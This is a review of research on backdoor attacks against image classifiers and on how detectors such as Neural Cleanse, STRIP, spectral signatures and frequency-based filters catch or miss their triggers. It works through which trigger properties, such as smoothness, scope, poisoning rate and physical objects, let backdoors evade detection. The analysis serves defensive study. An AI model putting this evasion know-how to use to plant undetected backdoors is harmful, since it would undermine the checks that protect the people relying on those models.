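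The search recovered a pattern resembling the real trigger only for the noise that altered few pixels. For the other two noise patterns, it found the right class through a change that looked quite different. Neural Cleanse can therefore expose a faint trigger without reconstructing it, as long as some small change to the image has the same effect. The researchers still conclude that their triggers can evade detectors, because the search has trouble recovering an invisible pattern. Their own universal tests contradict this claim about detection, although a poor reconstruction could still hamper a defender trying to remove the backdoor with it.

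In the source-specific tests, the trigger turned signs of class 4 into class 7 and was not meant to work on other signs. Attack success rates were between 93.8% and 97.4%. Neural Cleanse never flagged class 7, but it flagged two or three other classes in each of the four models, so a defender who rejects any model with a flagged class would have rejected them all. The researchers give no result for a clean model of the same type, so it is unclear whether this counts as successful detection. If Neural Cleanse also flags classes 0, 1 and 2 in a clean model, those flags do not help distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

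The trigger's scope, universal or source-specific, can explain why Neural Cleanse found the target in one case and missed it in the other. The researchers give this explanation, citing an earlier critique of Neural Cleanse. Visibility cannot explain the difference, because the three noise patterns had the same size limits in both tests.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the universal models had a poisoning rate of 10%, while the source-specific ones used 990 or 1,980 altered images, about 2.5% or 5% of the original training set. There was also no source-specific test with a visible square. If Neural Cleanse missed that too, it would further strengthen the case that the attack's scope explains the misses.

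In the last set of models, each of the 43 classes was the target of its own trigger. The highest anomaly index in each model was between 1.22 and 1.80, below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse flagged nothing. Invisibility need not explain this failure, because Wang and colleagues had seen the same failure with visible triggers.

Source-specific triggers can cause trouble for all three kinds of software check. Gao and colleagues had already concluded that STRIP is not effective against them. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which such triggers left altered and clean images hard to tell apart in the feature space that training-data detectors examine.

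*Invisible Backdoor Attacks* also claims that STRIP is ineffective against its triggers. It argues that blending an image with another destroys a faint pattern, so the network's answer varies as it would for a clean image. The researchers did not test this. It may hold for some patterns, but STRIP had caught almost every image with Gao and colleagues' faintest trigger. A network that has learned a faint pattern well may still respond to it after blending.

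The paper offers even less on detectors that search the training data. It mentions that these methods use statistical analysis, then argues that people would find it hard to spot anything odd in the images and laborious to look through so many. That argument addresses human inspection and leaves open whether statistical analysis would reveal the trigger.

### The warp and what the network learned from it

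Nguyen and Tran reported that the warp got past people and several detectors. The anomaly index from Neural Cleanse stayed below 2 on all four of their datasets (digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and faces), and for digits and everyday objects it was lower than for clean models. In the STRIP test, warped images had about the same range of entropy as clean ones. Spectral signature scores did not separate 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images from 1,172 warped ones. Nguyen and Tran note that this last test falls outside their scenario, in which the attacker trains the network and the defender never sees the training data.

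One experiment in the same paper shows that invisibility was not enough to escape Neural Cleanse. Some networks learned to respond to small pixel-level traces that warping leaves behind instead of to the warp itself. They were about as accurate on clean images as networks that learned the warp, and the backdoor worked about as well, but Neural Cleanse detected them. The change it found for the target class was a set of scattered points, much smaller than the change required for a clean network. The trigger looked the same to people in both cases, so whether Neural Cleanse found a shortcut depended on what the network had learned to respond to.

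Nguyen and Tran's explanations for the other results do not depend on whether people can see the trigger either. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that replaces part of the picture, while a warp moves pixels that are already there. STRIP's blending changes the picture's content and so breaks the warp. For spectral signatures, they suggest only tentatively that a few neurons dominated the response to the trigger in older attacks, which made altered images stand out, and that the warp does not have this effect.

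All three detectors might also have missed a much stronger, plainly visible warp for the same reasons, but Nguyen and Tran did not test this. Their results are evidence that these detectors were poorly suited to warping. From 2022, detectors that search the network's internal features found the warp.

### Triggers that change from image to image

Li, Li and colleagues argue more directly against invisibility as the explanation. They say early detectors worked mainly because every altered image carried the same trigger, whatever it looked like, so a trigger that differs from image to image would defeat them.

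To test this, Li and colleagues compared three triggers on photographs of objects in 200 classes and of 100 people's faces. The first was a visible white square with a cross in it. The second was a much fainter version of the same square, and the third was noise that differed from image to image. All three backdoors had attack success rates of at least 95.8%.

The faint square left images far closer to the originals than the changing noise did, with a PSNR of 45.8 dB against 27.2 dB on the object photographs. The visible square scored 25.6 dB. Yet Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern resembling the square, in the correct corner, for both the visible and faint versions. For the changing noise, it recovered a meaningless pattern and gave a lower anomaly index. STRIP also had more difficulty with the noise than with either square. SentiNet located both squares but failed on the noise.

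If a smaller change were enough to defeat these detectors, the faint square should have been the hardest to find. However, the square covered only about 0.8% of the picture, so it could score well on PSNR and still be visible. Li and colleagues found it still quite obvious on dark backgrounds, while their own altered images looked natural to them, though they did not test this with other people. The ranking by eye may therefore be the reverse of the ranking by PSNR, in which case the least visible trigger did escape.

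The changing noise also covered the whole image, whereas both squares stayed in one corner. SentiNet looks for a compact region, so it would have trouble with such noise even if the noise were identical every time.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They added the noise made for one image to a different image. On the object photographs, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, so the trigger depended on the image. On the faces, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. The face model's trigger was therefore close to universal in practice, perhaps because faces are so alike, as the researchers suggest.

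The detectors still had trouble with it. DF-TND makes one change to all images and looks for a class whose score then rises much more than the others. It failed to single out the target class on either dataset. The trigger's dependence on the image could reasonably explain the failure on the object photographs, but it is a weak explanation for the faces, where a single pattern would have activated the backdoor on nearly every picture. The spread of the noise, its faintness, or a limitation of DF-TND may have mattered more.

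Li and colleagues also ran spectral signatures on 50 clean and 50 altered images. The clean images received unexpectedly high outlier scores, which disrupted the ranking the method relies on. They present this as evasion, but a test with so few images gives only a rough idea of how many altered images a defender would miss.

### Invisibility and evasion, still reported together

The 2025 paper *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* still links the two ideas despite these results. In 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported both properties for one trigger. Besides the test in which people did no better than chance, they ran Neural Cleanse on models for three datasets, and the anomaly index stayed below the threshold each time. The backdoors worked, with attack success rates of about 98% on two of the datasets and 72% on the third.

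The trigger is meant to work on images from any class and has only one target class, so its scope does not explain this result. The researchers describe the trigger as fixed, but the pixels it changes can differ from one image to the next, which is one reason a search for a single patch might fail. The trigger's faintness might also explain the result, but the study has no visible trigger of the same kind for comparison.

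Neural Cleanse was also the only detector in the study. The other defence that Xiang and colleagues tried, DataElixir, cleans images to weaken a trigger but does not detect whether one is present. It lowered the attack success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points. The altered images in this attack keep their correct labels, so a person checking the training data would not see the trigger or find a wrong label. The researchers did not test activation clustering or spectral signatures, so it is unknown whether either would find those images.

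## From 2020: triggers in plain sight that detectors missed

Early detectors caught some triggers that people could barely see but missed some obvious ones. In the best-known demonstration, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues trained face-recognition models whose triggers were ordinary objects that people wear.

### Sunglasses, stickers and a bandana

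Most earlier experiments added the trigger by editing a finished picture. Wenger and colleagues instead photographed ten volunteers wearing real objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary face tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photos, indoors and outdoors. Each model learned to recognise the ten people, and its backdoor made it identify anyone wearing the trigger as one of them, the target class. The poisoning rate was 25%, and each person served as the target class in turn.

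Six of the seven objects had attack success rates of 98% to 100% in one common type of network. The earrings reached only 69%, so the researchers left them out when they tested the four standard detectors from 2018 and 2019.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: backdoored models flagged | Spectral signatures: altered photos found | Activation clustering: altered photos found | STRIP: triggered inputs caught |
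|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

STRIP ran at a false positive rate of 5%, so it flagged the outlined tattoo only about twice as often as clean photos. Activation clustering did worse than it appears to in the table, because it wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean data and found at most 54% of the altered photos for any object. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed a larger share of the clean photos than of the altered ones.

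Everyday objects can also serve as triggers outside face recognition. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) built working backdoors from objects that already appear in the large photo collections ImageNet and Open Images. They note that these triggers have similar properties to the worn objects that evaded detectors.

The face-recognition results show that a visible trigger can get past detectors. Because the detectors failed for different reasons, the results do not establish that worn objects are hard to detect in general.

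### Surviving the blend

STRIP blends each input with clean images and flags it if the model's answer stays steady. Wenger and colleagues argue that blending makes worn objects less visible, so the model's answers vary as they would for a clean photo. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks* makes almost the same argument, that blending destroys a faint pattern. Visibility does not explain this weakness, since it could affect both sunglasses and a pattern nobody can see.

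Suppose the blend is a plain average of two pictures. A white sticker that makes a pixel 100 steps brighter makes the blended pixel 50 steps brighter, and a faint pattern that changes a pixel by 4 steps changes the blended pixel by 2. Both triggers keep half their strength, but they are now mixed with the edges and colours of another picture. STRIP catches a trigger if the network still responds to it in the blend, which depends on what the network has learned.

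The strength of that response need not match how visible the trigger is to people. STRIP had caught nearly every image with Gao and colleagues' almost imperceptible overlay, but it caught only 39% of those with the bandana, even at a false positive rate ten times as high. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different images and networks. Wenger and colleagues do not report how often blended photos with a trigger still received the target class, which would have tested their explanation directly.

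Later tests fit the explanation. In *IDEA* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, STRIP caught 93.7% of the inputs with a patch, at a false positive rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of those with any other trigger, including pop-up windows. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports perfect detection of a visible patch but uneven results across other kinds of trigger. The pattern also holds for sound. In *STEP* (2026), STRIP had an AUROC of at least 99.97% on added tones and natural sounds, which still dominated the model's answer after mixing. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input above a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

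If a trigger escapes because blending fades it, a detector can blend more gently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, describe TRACE, an input filter for models that locate and name several objects in one picture. TRACE mixes in different backgrounds at 15% opacity, so everything in the original picture keeps 85% of its contrast. It then measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies. The model's confidence in an ordinary object depends partly on the surroundings, so it changes with the background, whereas its response to a trigger tends to stay steady.

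Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on seven attacks and report an AUROC 30% better than earlier filters achieved. They also found that some harmless objects behave like triggers. A stop sign, for example, has such a uniform shape and colour that models recognise it confidently almost anywhere. A steady response is evidence of a shortcut in the network, but some shortcuts come from ordinary training, so TRACE compares each suspicious object with reference pictures of its class and ignores those that match.

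### How much of the picture changes

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that needs an unusually small change to the image. Wang and colleagues justify this with a simple bound. Applying the trigger itself is one way to send every image to the target class, so the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger:

δₜ ≤ |T|,

where δₜ is the size of the smallest change for target class t, and |T| is the size of the trigger. A solid 4 by 4 square guarantees a change of size 16 or less. A 16 by 16 square guarantees only 256 or less, which is a quarter of a 32 by 32 image. Clean classes may need no more than that, so the target class no longer stands out.

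The bound explains why Neural Cleanse missed the largest white squares even though they were the easiest for people to see. Wang and colleagues found that the change the search recovered grew with the square until it was as large as the changes for clean classes. When they instead made the pattern complicated, by giving every pixel of a small square a random colour, Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried.

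The size limit also depends on how many classes the model has. Wang and colleagues reason that a model with more classes needs larger changes to send all images to a clean class, so a larger trigger can still stand out by comparison. This fits their results, where the limit was about twice as high for a model with 1,283 classes as for one with ten.

Wenger and colleagues' models had only ten classes, and a bandana covers much of a face, so size may explain why Neural Cleanse flagged none of the bandana models. Size cannot explain why it also missed every tattoo model, since the tattoos were about as small as the earrings, and it flagged six of the ten models with dot stickers. Neural Cleanse may have missed the tattoos because it searches for one fixed pattern in one place, while a real object's angle, lighting and position change from photo to photo. But the stickers varied in these ways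 too, so this explanation is also incomplete.

Like worn objects, facial expressions and photo filters can serve as visible triggers that change much of a face. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) report in *FaceHack* that the early detectors mostly missed expressions and filters.

### Shared features or too many altered photos

Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that altered and clean images produce different activations in the network. Wenger and colleagues argue that worn objects break this assumption because the features the network uses for clean photos may already include real objects. As evidence, they measured the correlation between activations for clean photos and for photos with a trigger. In the last fully connected layer, it ranged from 0.33 for sunglasses to 0.74 for the filled-in tattoo, where 1 would be a perfect match.

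This overlap may contribute to the failure, but it does not predict which objects the detectors find. If it did, activation clustering should have done best on the sunglasses, but it found 47% of the photos with sunglasses and 48% of those with the filled-in tattoo. Spectral signatures found 41% and 44%.

The poisoning rate is another possible explanation. The training set had about 430 clean photos, or roughly 43 per person. A poisoning rate of 25% adds about 143 altered photos, all labelled as the same person, so altered photos made up around 77% of the target class. Activation clustering, at least in its simplest form, treats the smaller group in a class as suspicious, and here that group was the clean photos.

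Spectral signatures has the same problem. It scores images by their distance from the class average. Let ε be the share of the class that is altered, and Δ the difference between the average features of altered and clean images. The average altered image then lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the class average, and the average clean image lies ε‖Δ‖ from it. With ε = 0.77, these distances are 0.23‖Δ‖ and 0.77‖Δ‖. The detector squares the distance, so along Δ a typical clean image would score about 11 times as high as a typical altered one. The detector would therefore remove clean images even if the two groups were perfectly separate.

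Wenger and colleagues report detection results only for worn objects, not for a patch edited into photos at the same poisoning rate. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of using real objects from the effect of using so many altered photos. This weakens the evidence about the two training-data detectors but matters less for STRIP, which does not use the training data.

After Wenger and colleagues removed the photos that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. About 80 altered photos, more than half of the total, were still in the training set, which helps to explain why the drop was so small.

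### What a person could notice

When a trigger is visible, people may be able to notice an attack that software misses. In Wenger and colleagues' training data, roughly three out of four photos under the target's name showed somebody else. Anyone who knew the faces could have spotted this without thinking about triggers. People have less of an advantage once the model is in use, because a guard has no reason to find a visitor's sunglasses odd.

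When the trigger is an everyday object, common objects that resemble it can also set off the backdoor by accident. To measure this, Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing 26 accessories, including scarves, masks, headbands and jewellery, and ran the photos through models whose trigger was a bandana or sunglasses.

In the bandana models, more than half of the other accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among those that did so most often. An owner who tested such a model on photos of people in hats might see several of them identified as the same person and start to investigate.

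Accidental activation was less common in the sunglasses models. The 26 accessories activated the backdoor 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. Accidental activation can therefore expose a backdoor, but a defender cannot rely on it.

### Newer detectors and physical objects

Objects similar to the trigger often activate the backdoor too, and a detector can use this. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) start with a search like that of Neural Cleanse. They compare the resulting pattern with pictures of accessories such as hats, masks, bow ties and sunglasses, and find where on the face each accessory would match it best. They then paste each accessory onto clean photos and count how many the model assigns to the suspected target class. They flag the model if any accessory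 moves more than a set share of the photos to that class.

The method can work without the attacker's exact object. In 50 backdoored models, it placed an accessory of the right type and colour among its top five candidates 74% of the time. In 92% of the models, the accessory it chose redirected more than 80% of the photos, so some accessories of the wrong type or colour also worked.

Telling backdoored models from clean ones was harder. In a test with ten of each, the AUROC was 0.817. At one threshold, the researchers report catching 94% of backdoored models but wrongly flagging 50% of clean ones. They suggest that some of these false alarms reflect real weaknesses that the models acquired by accident. The work was released in 2025 but appears to be several years older, since it describes Wenger and colleagues' study as recent.

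Another approach is to ask a general-purpose AI model whether a picture looks suspicious. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) showed face photos to five vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, and took a majority vote. Across two sets of 100 photos, the vote flagged all 27 altered images and wrongly flagged 6 of the 173 clean ones. Individual models varied widely. On one set, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged nearly half the clean photos.

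This kind of detector examines the picture and ignores how the backdoored network responds to it, so whether people can see the trigger matters much more. The triggers in the test were digital patches and makeup, and the instructions asked about hats or glasses that looked digitally inserted. Real sunglasses in a real photo would show no signs of digital insertion. In *IDEA*, a vision-language model acting as a judge caught 48.1% of inputs with pop-ups, which STRIP mostly missed, but at most 2.8% of inputs with any other trigger, including the patch that STRIP caught reliably.

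The strongest recent results concern objects that take up a small part of the view. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It tracks how uncertain the model is about each part of the image, layer by layer, and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from normal runs. It then covers small regions of the image, each at most about 6% of the view. If covering one returns the pattern to normal, the defense paints over that region before the robot acts.

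In simulation, the detector caught 3,989 of 4,000 runs with a trigger and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. Fu and colleagues also tested a real robot, using a purple block as the trigger. In 30 attempts at each task, the block cut the robot's successes from 17 to 1 at moving strawberries and from 28 to 1 at stacking blocks. With the defence running, the robot succeeded 15 times with the strawberries and 24 times at stacking. These figures measure how well the robot recovered, which depends on repairing the image as well as detecting the trigger.

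A purple block suits this method because covering it removes the trigger and leaves most of the scene intact. Fu and colleagues exclude semantic triggers from their claims. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* defines these as naturally occurring features of a scene, such as the colour of someone's clothes. It reports that simple input filters often miss these triggers because they match patterns in ordinary data.

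Some defences try to disable a trigger as well as detect it. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) reports cutting the success rate of an attack labelled "Physical" from 97.8% to 1.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 89.1% to 86.7%. The test used the small pictures of CIFAR-10, which are a poor substitute for photographs of people wearing real objects. None of the three newer studies of face photos and robots repeats Wenger and colleagues' test with worn accessories, so it is still unknown how well current detectors would do on the sunglasses and bandana from that test.

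## From 2021: detecting invisible triggers in an image's frequencies

Activation clustering and spectral signatures had both failed on raw pixels. In 2021, researchers showed that they could detect a trigger in an image without using the network if they first converted the pixels into spatial frequencies.

### Spatial frequency and the discrete cosine transform

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. Sharp edges and fine textures contain high frequencies.

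If the brightness of eight pixels in a row rises steadily from 100 to 107, neighbours differ by 1. Alternately adding 2 and subtracting 2 along the row gives 102, 99, 104, 101, 106, 103, 108, 105, and the differences now alternate between −3 and +5. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a person is unlikely to notice a change of 2. An image altered this way throughout would have a PSNR of 42.1 dB, which is very close to the original. But its brightness would switch between rising and falling at every pixel, which is rare in a photograph.

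The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures this. It describes the row as a sum of cosine waves, and calculates how much of each wave the row contains:

Dₖ = wₖ Σₓ gₓ cos[π(x + ½)k / 8],

where gₓ is the brightness of pixel x, counted from 0 to 7, and the weight wₖ is √(1/8) for k = 0 and ½ otherwise. For k = 0 the cosine is constant, so D₀ depends only on the average brightness. For k = 1 the wave falls once from one end of the row to the other, and for k = 7 it changes sign at every pixel.

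Altering the row changes D₁ from −6.4 to −5.4 and D₇ from −0.05 to 5.1. The highest frequency becomes about a hundred times as strong, although no pixel changes by more than 2.

For a whole image, the DCT uses waves that run across and down. A 32-by-32-pixel image gives 1,024 numbers for each colour channel. The transform loses no information, and JPEG compression also uses it.

### What Zeng and colleagues found

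*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the frequencies of clean and triggered images. In natural images, the strength of a frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the strength to about a quarter. All eight triggers in the study added unusually strong high frequencies.

The triggers added high frequencies for different reasons. A patch with sharp edges contains many high frequencies. An overlay mixes two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels vary more. Faint noise is a fine pattern. One trigger consisted of facial features made by an image generator, and such generators leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge an image.

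Zeng and colleagues then trained a detector on clean images and on copies edited with white blocks, coloured blocks, random noise, shadows or faint blends with another image. They converted every image with the DCT and trained a small neural network to tell the clean images from the edited ones. Its training did not use the real triggers, the backdoored model or the model's output, so a defender could use it to check both training data and the inputs a model receives once it is in use.

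The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. The datasets were CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and photographs of celebrities. For comparison, the researchers trained detectors on the same images without the DCT. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Trigger | Caught from frequencies | Caught from raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.50% | 1.38% |
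| Square from an earlier attack on face recognition | 99.82% | 12.59% |
| Watermark from the same attack | 99.99% | 72.19% |
| Small natural image | 99.61% | 10.24% |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| Noise, small overall size | 99.99% | 56.46% |
| Noise, few altered pixels | 100% | 0.00% |

The two noise patterns come from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks*. Neural Cleanse had also found the target class when these triggers were universal. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether people could see the patterns, but the noise with a small overall size is surely harder to see than a white square, and the detector missed the square far more often.

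The gap was even wider with a simpler, linear detector, which only adds up the frequencies with fixed weights. It caught every image with that noise but only 28% of those with the white square. It also flagged about 21% of clean images, so it did little better on the square than flagging images at random. It caught half of the images with noise in only a few pixels. The network needed six convolutional layers to catch more than 90% of the images with the white square.

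These results conflict with a broad claim in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that triggers spread over many pixels or hidden in frequency bands are substantially harder to detect than local patches, because spread-out triggers leave only subtle traces in the pixels. A patch detector will probably miss such triggers for that reason, but their traces can be strong in the image's frequencies.

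Zeng and colleagues indirectly helped the detector by choosing edits that resembled known attacks. A random white block is much like a white square, and a random blend much like the cartoon overlay. The test therefore shows that the detector can recognise new examples of familiar kinds of editing. It would probably do worse on real sunglasses in an unedited photograph.

### Working out the false alarms

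Zeng and colleagues report accuracy and the share of triggered images caught, but not the false positive rate. It can be worked out, because half of each test set was clean. Accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that the detector passes, so

false positive rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the frequency detector's accuracy was 98.85% for the noise with a small overall size. Its false positive rate was therefore 1 + 0.9999 − 1.9770, or about 2.3%. The raw-pixel detector's rate was about 1.8%, so the frequency detector's better result did not come from flagging many more clean images.

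Whether a 2.3% false-positive rate is acceptable depends on how the detector is used. In a training set of 50,000 images, 150 of which carry a trigger, it would flag those 150 and about 1,140 clean images, which the defender could discard without losing much training data. If it screened a model's inputs instead, it would reject about one clean image in 44.

The detector was much less reliable on unfamiliar images. When Zeng and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 detector on German traffic signs, it caught 99.95% of the images with the same noise, but its accuracy fell to 68.40%. It wrongly flagged about 63% of clean images (1 + 0.9995 − 2 × 0.6840). A detector trained on traffic signs from the start wrongly flagged about 12%.

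The researchers then trained the CIFAR-10 detector further on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 edited ones. This cut the false positive rate to about 17% for most triggers, but detection of the cartoon overlay fell from 96% to 46%. A defender can start with a detector trained on public images, but needs clean images from the actual system to adjust it and to measure its false positive rate.

### Triggers without the high frequencies

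A backdoor does not need high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues also tested smooth triggers, whose frequencies resemble those of natural images. On traffic signs, their original detector caught only 55.3% of images with a smooth trigger, compared with at least 92.5% for every earlier trigger.

They then trained the detector further on images with the smooth trigger, and its detection rate rose to 85.5%. The published F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, imply a false positive rate of about 11% before this training and 13% after it. The attack success rate was 97.9% without a detector, 41.0% with the original one and 13.3% with the retrained one.

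How well the detector caught unfamiliar triggers depended on its training examples. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues first trained it on simple patterns with the high frequencies filtered out. It recognised the pattern it was trained on with 95.7% accuracy but failed on other smooth triggers. When they trained it on the stronger smooth trigger instead, it recognised that trigger with 82.5% accuracy and caught 89.4% of images with filtered patterns it had not seen.

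Zeng and colleagues explain this by how close the triggered images lay to clean ones in the detector's internal representation. Images with the strong smooth trigger lay closest, so a boundary that separated them from clean images also separated the easier cases. This is a reason to expect success against weaker triggers of the same kind, but not against a trigger whose images lie even closer to clean ones.

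Meta Neural Analysis, which trains a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, improved in the same way. Its AUROC for models with a smooth trigger was 0.078, far worse than guessing, and rose to 0.694 when its training included smooth triggers. That is better than guessing but not accurate enough to rely on.

A smooth trigger is not necessarily invisible. Zeng and colleagues describe their smooth triggers as stealthy, but they did not test whether people could see them. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, call these triggers "spatially visible". Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, put them in a "semi-visibility" group with faint overlays, separate from triggers that are nearly imperceptible. If these later papers are right, the trigger that was hardest for the frequency detector to catch in Zeng and colleagues' tests was easier for people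 to see than some that it caught almost every time.

### Other researchers' tests of the detector

Two later studies ran the frequency detector on a wider range of triggers. Qi and colleagues used it to search training data. *BaDExpert* (2023) used it to filter inputs and reported how often an attack still succeeded. The results below from both studies are for CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Altered training images caught | Attack success rate, without and with the filter |
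|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 100% | 100% → 0% |
| Overlay | 90.7% | 91.9% → 10.8% |
| Noise that differs from image to image | 80.3% | 99.9% → 0% |
| Slightly coarser colours | Not tested | 99.8% → 0% |
| Regular wave over the whole image | 41.0% | 82.7% → 43.5% |
| Warp | 6.1% | 93.7% → 86.5% |

*BaDExpert* attributes the last two failures to stealthier triggers, but that explanation does not fit the rest of the table. The changing noise and the coarser colours are also meant to be invisible, and the filter stopped both completely. The wave, however, can be visible as a pattern in the background.

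Smoothness is a better explanation. A warp adds no sharp edges, and a regular wave is concentrated in a narrow range of frequencies, whereas noise or a sharp-edged square affects many. Coarser colours replace gradual changes with small steps that people may not notice but that show up in the DCT.

The false positive rate varied as much as the detection rate. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the detector flagged 0.8% of the images in a clean CIFAR-10 training set, but 34.4% in a clean set of traffic signs. On traffic signs with the warp attack, it flagged 33.9% of warped images and 40.7% of clean ones, so a flag was weak evidence that an image was clean.

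*BaDExpert* also reports an AUROC of only about 75% for the detector, even for triggers that the filter stopped every time. The researchers computed this score on images with added noise. The score is probably low because the detector flags ordinary noise as well as triggers, which would be a problem for a camera in poor light.

The warp and the wave still left evidence in the network's behaviour. BaDExpert's own detector compares the suspect model with a copy trained to forget its normal task but keep the backdoor. If the copy and the original give the same answer for an input, the backdoor probably produced that answer. This method had an AUROC of 99.7% on the warp and 99.8% on the wave.

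### Which frequencies the network uses

Hammoud and colleagues' detector, FREAK, looks for frequencies that affect the model's answer, whether or not they are unusually strong in the image. If a trigger occupies particular frequencies, a backdoored model should depend on those frequencies when the trigger is present.

FREAK first converts the image with the Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT. For every frequency, it calculates how much the score of the predicted class would change if that frequency became slightly stronger. In symbols, this is the gradient

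∂f꜀(x) / ∂|F(x)|,

where f꜀(x) is the score of the predicted class for image x, and |F(x)| is the list of frequency strengths. The detector marks the 5,000 frequencies with the largest values and measures how far their distribution is from the average for clean images. It flags the image if this distance is unusual compared with the distances for other clean images. The defender needs 160 clean images and access to the model's gradients, but no examples of a trigger.

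Hammoud and colleagues tested FREAK on ImageNet photographs. Three of the triggers occupied chosen frequencies, and four others did not.

| Trigger | Triggered images caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen frequencies, PSNR 49.5 dB | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| Chosen frequencies, PSNR 44.9 dB | 100% | 1.4% |
| Chosen low frequencies, PSNR 24.0 dB | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| Visible patch | 96.6% | 2.7% |
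| Regular wave | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Overlay | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Warp | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Of the three triggers placed in chosen frequencies, FREAK did best on the two that changed the image least. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the third was harder because it altered low frequencies, which a clean network already uses. If so, the size of the change mattered less than whether a clean network depends on the same frequencies.

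Older detectors had already struggled with one of these triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues report in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* that Neural Cleanse's score stayed below its detection threshold and that STRIP missed 77% to 98% of the triggered images. FREAK caught every image with that trigger.

The two frequency detectors have different weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues' detector caught most images with an overlay, and FREAK missed nearly all of them. FREAK did better on the wave, though the two tests used different images. Both missed the warp. A defender could run both detectors, but would then get false alarms from both.

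FREAK does not score as high on every recent trigger. In *Checkerboard* (2026), it detected 49.1% of the altered CIFAR-10 images, with a false positive rate of 13.9%.

### Frequency-based defences in 2025 and 2026

Some recent defences try to remove any trigger from an image, then use the change in the model's output to judge whether there was one. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) describes such a defence for users who can see only a model's predictions. It first shrinks the image, then uses a separate neural network to enlarge it again. If the model's prediction changes, the defence treats that as the result of breaking a trigger.

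If the answer stays the same, the defence converts the image into frequencies and divides them into bands, from low to high. It removes one band at a time, rebuilds the image and runs the model again. A changed answer suggests that the trigger was in the removed band. If no band changes the answer, the defence treats the image as clean and returns the original.

Miah and Bi tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The better version of their method cut the average attack success rate from 99.9% to 7.2%. The warping attack's rate fell to 5.2%, but the wave attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time. The rate for an attack labelled LF, which usually stands for low frequency, fell from 99.7% to 1.6%.

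The results were weaker on traffic signs, where attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time on average. The visible patch was the hardest of the ten to remove there and still succeeded 54.4% of the time, while LF never succeeded. Miah and Bi give no false positive rate, but accuracy on clean images indicates how much unnecessary changes hurt. It fell from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, from 93.3% to 82.6% on traffic signs, and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

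A trigger that changes pixels very little may also be easy to break. *BDFirewall* therefore adds slight noise to destroy nearly imperceptible triggers, then cleans the image. SampDetox, an earlier defence in Miah and Bi's comparison, also adds noise and then removes it. On CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate to 5.4% for the warp and 4.4% for the coarser colours, but the rate was still 98.8% for a visible 6-by-6-pixel patch. Miah and Bi suggest that the cleaning step may reconstruct such a patch.

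However, Li, Zhu and colleagues warn that visibility does not always predict how much noise a trigger can survive. A small patch barely changes an image's overall similarity score, yet only strong noise in the right place will destroy the patch. A defence that used the score to set its noise level could therefore add too little.

Other recent work applies the DCT to the training process instead of the images. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and propose changes to its weights. *ZORRO* (2025), which covers a related form of shared training, applies the DCT to such changes and checks the low frequencies for signs of a backdoor. *TASER* (2026) argues that an attacker who avoids suspicious high frequencies and imitates normal low ones will concentrate the backdoor in the middle frequencies, where a filter can find it.

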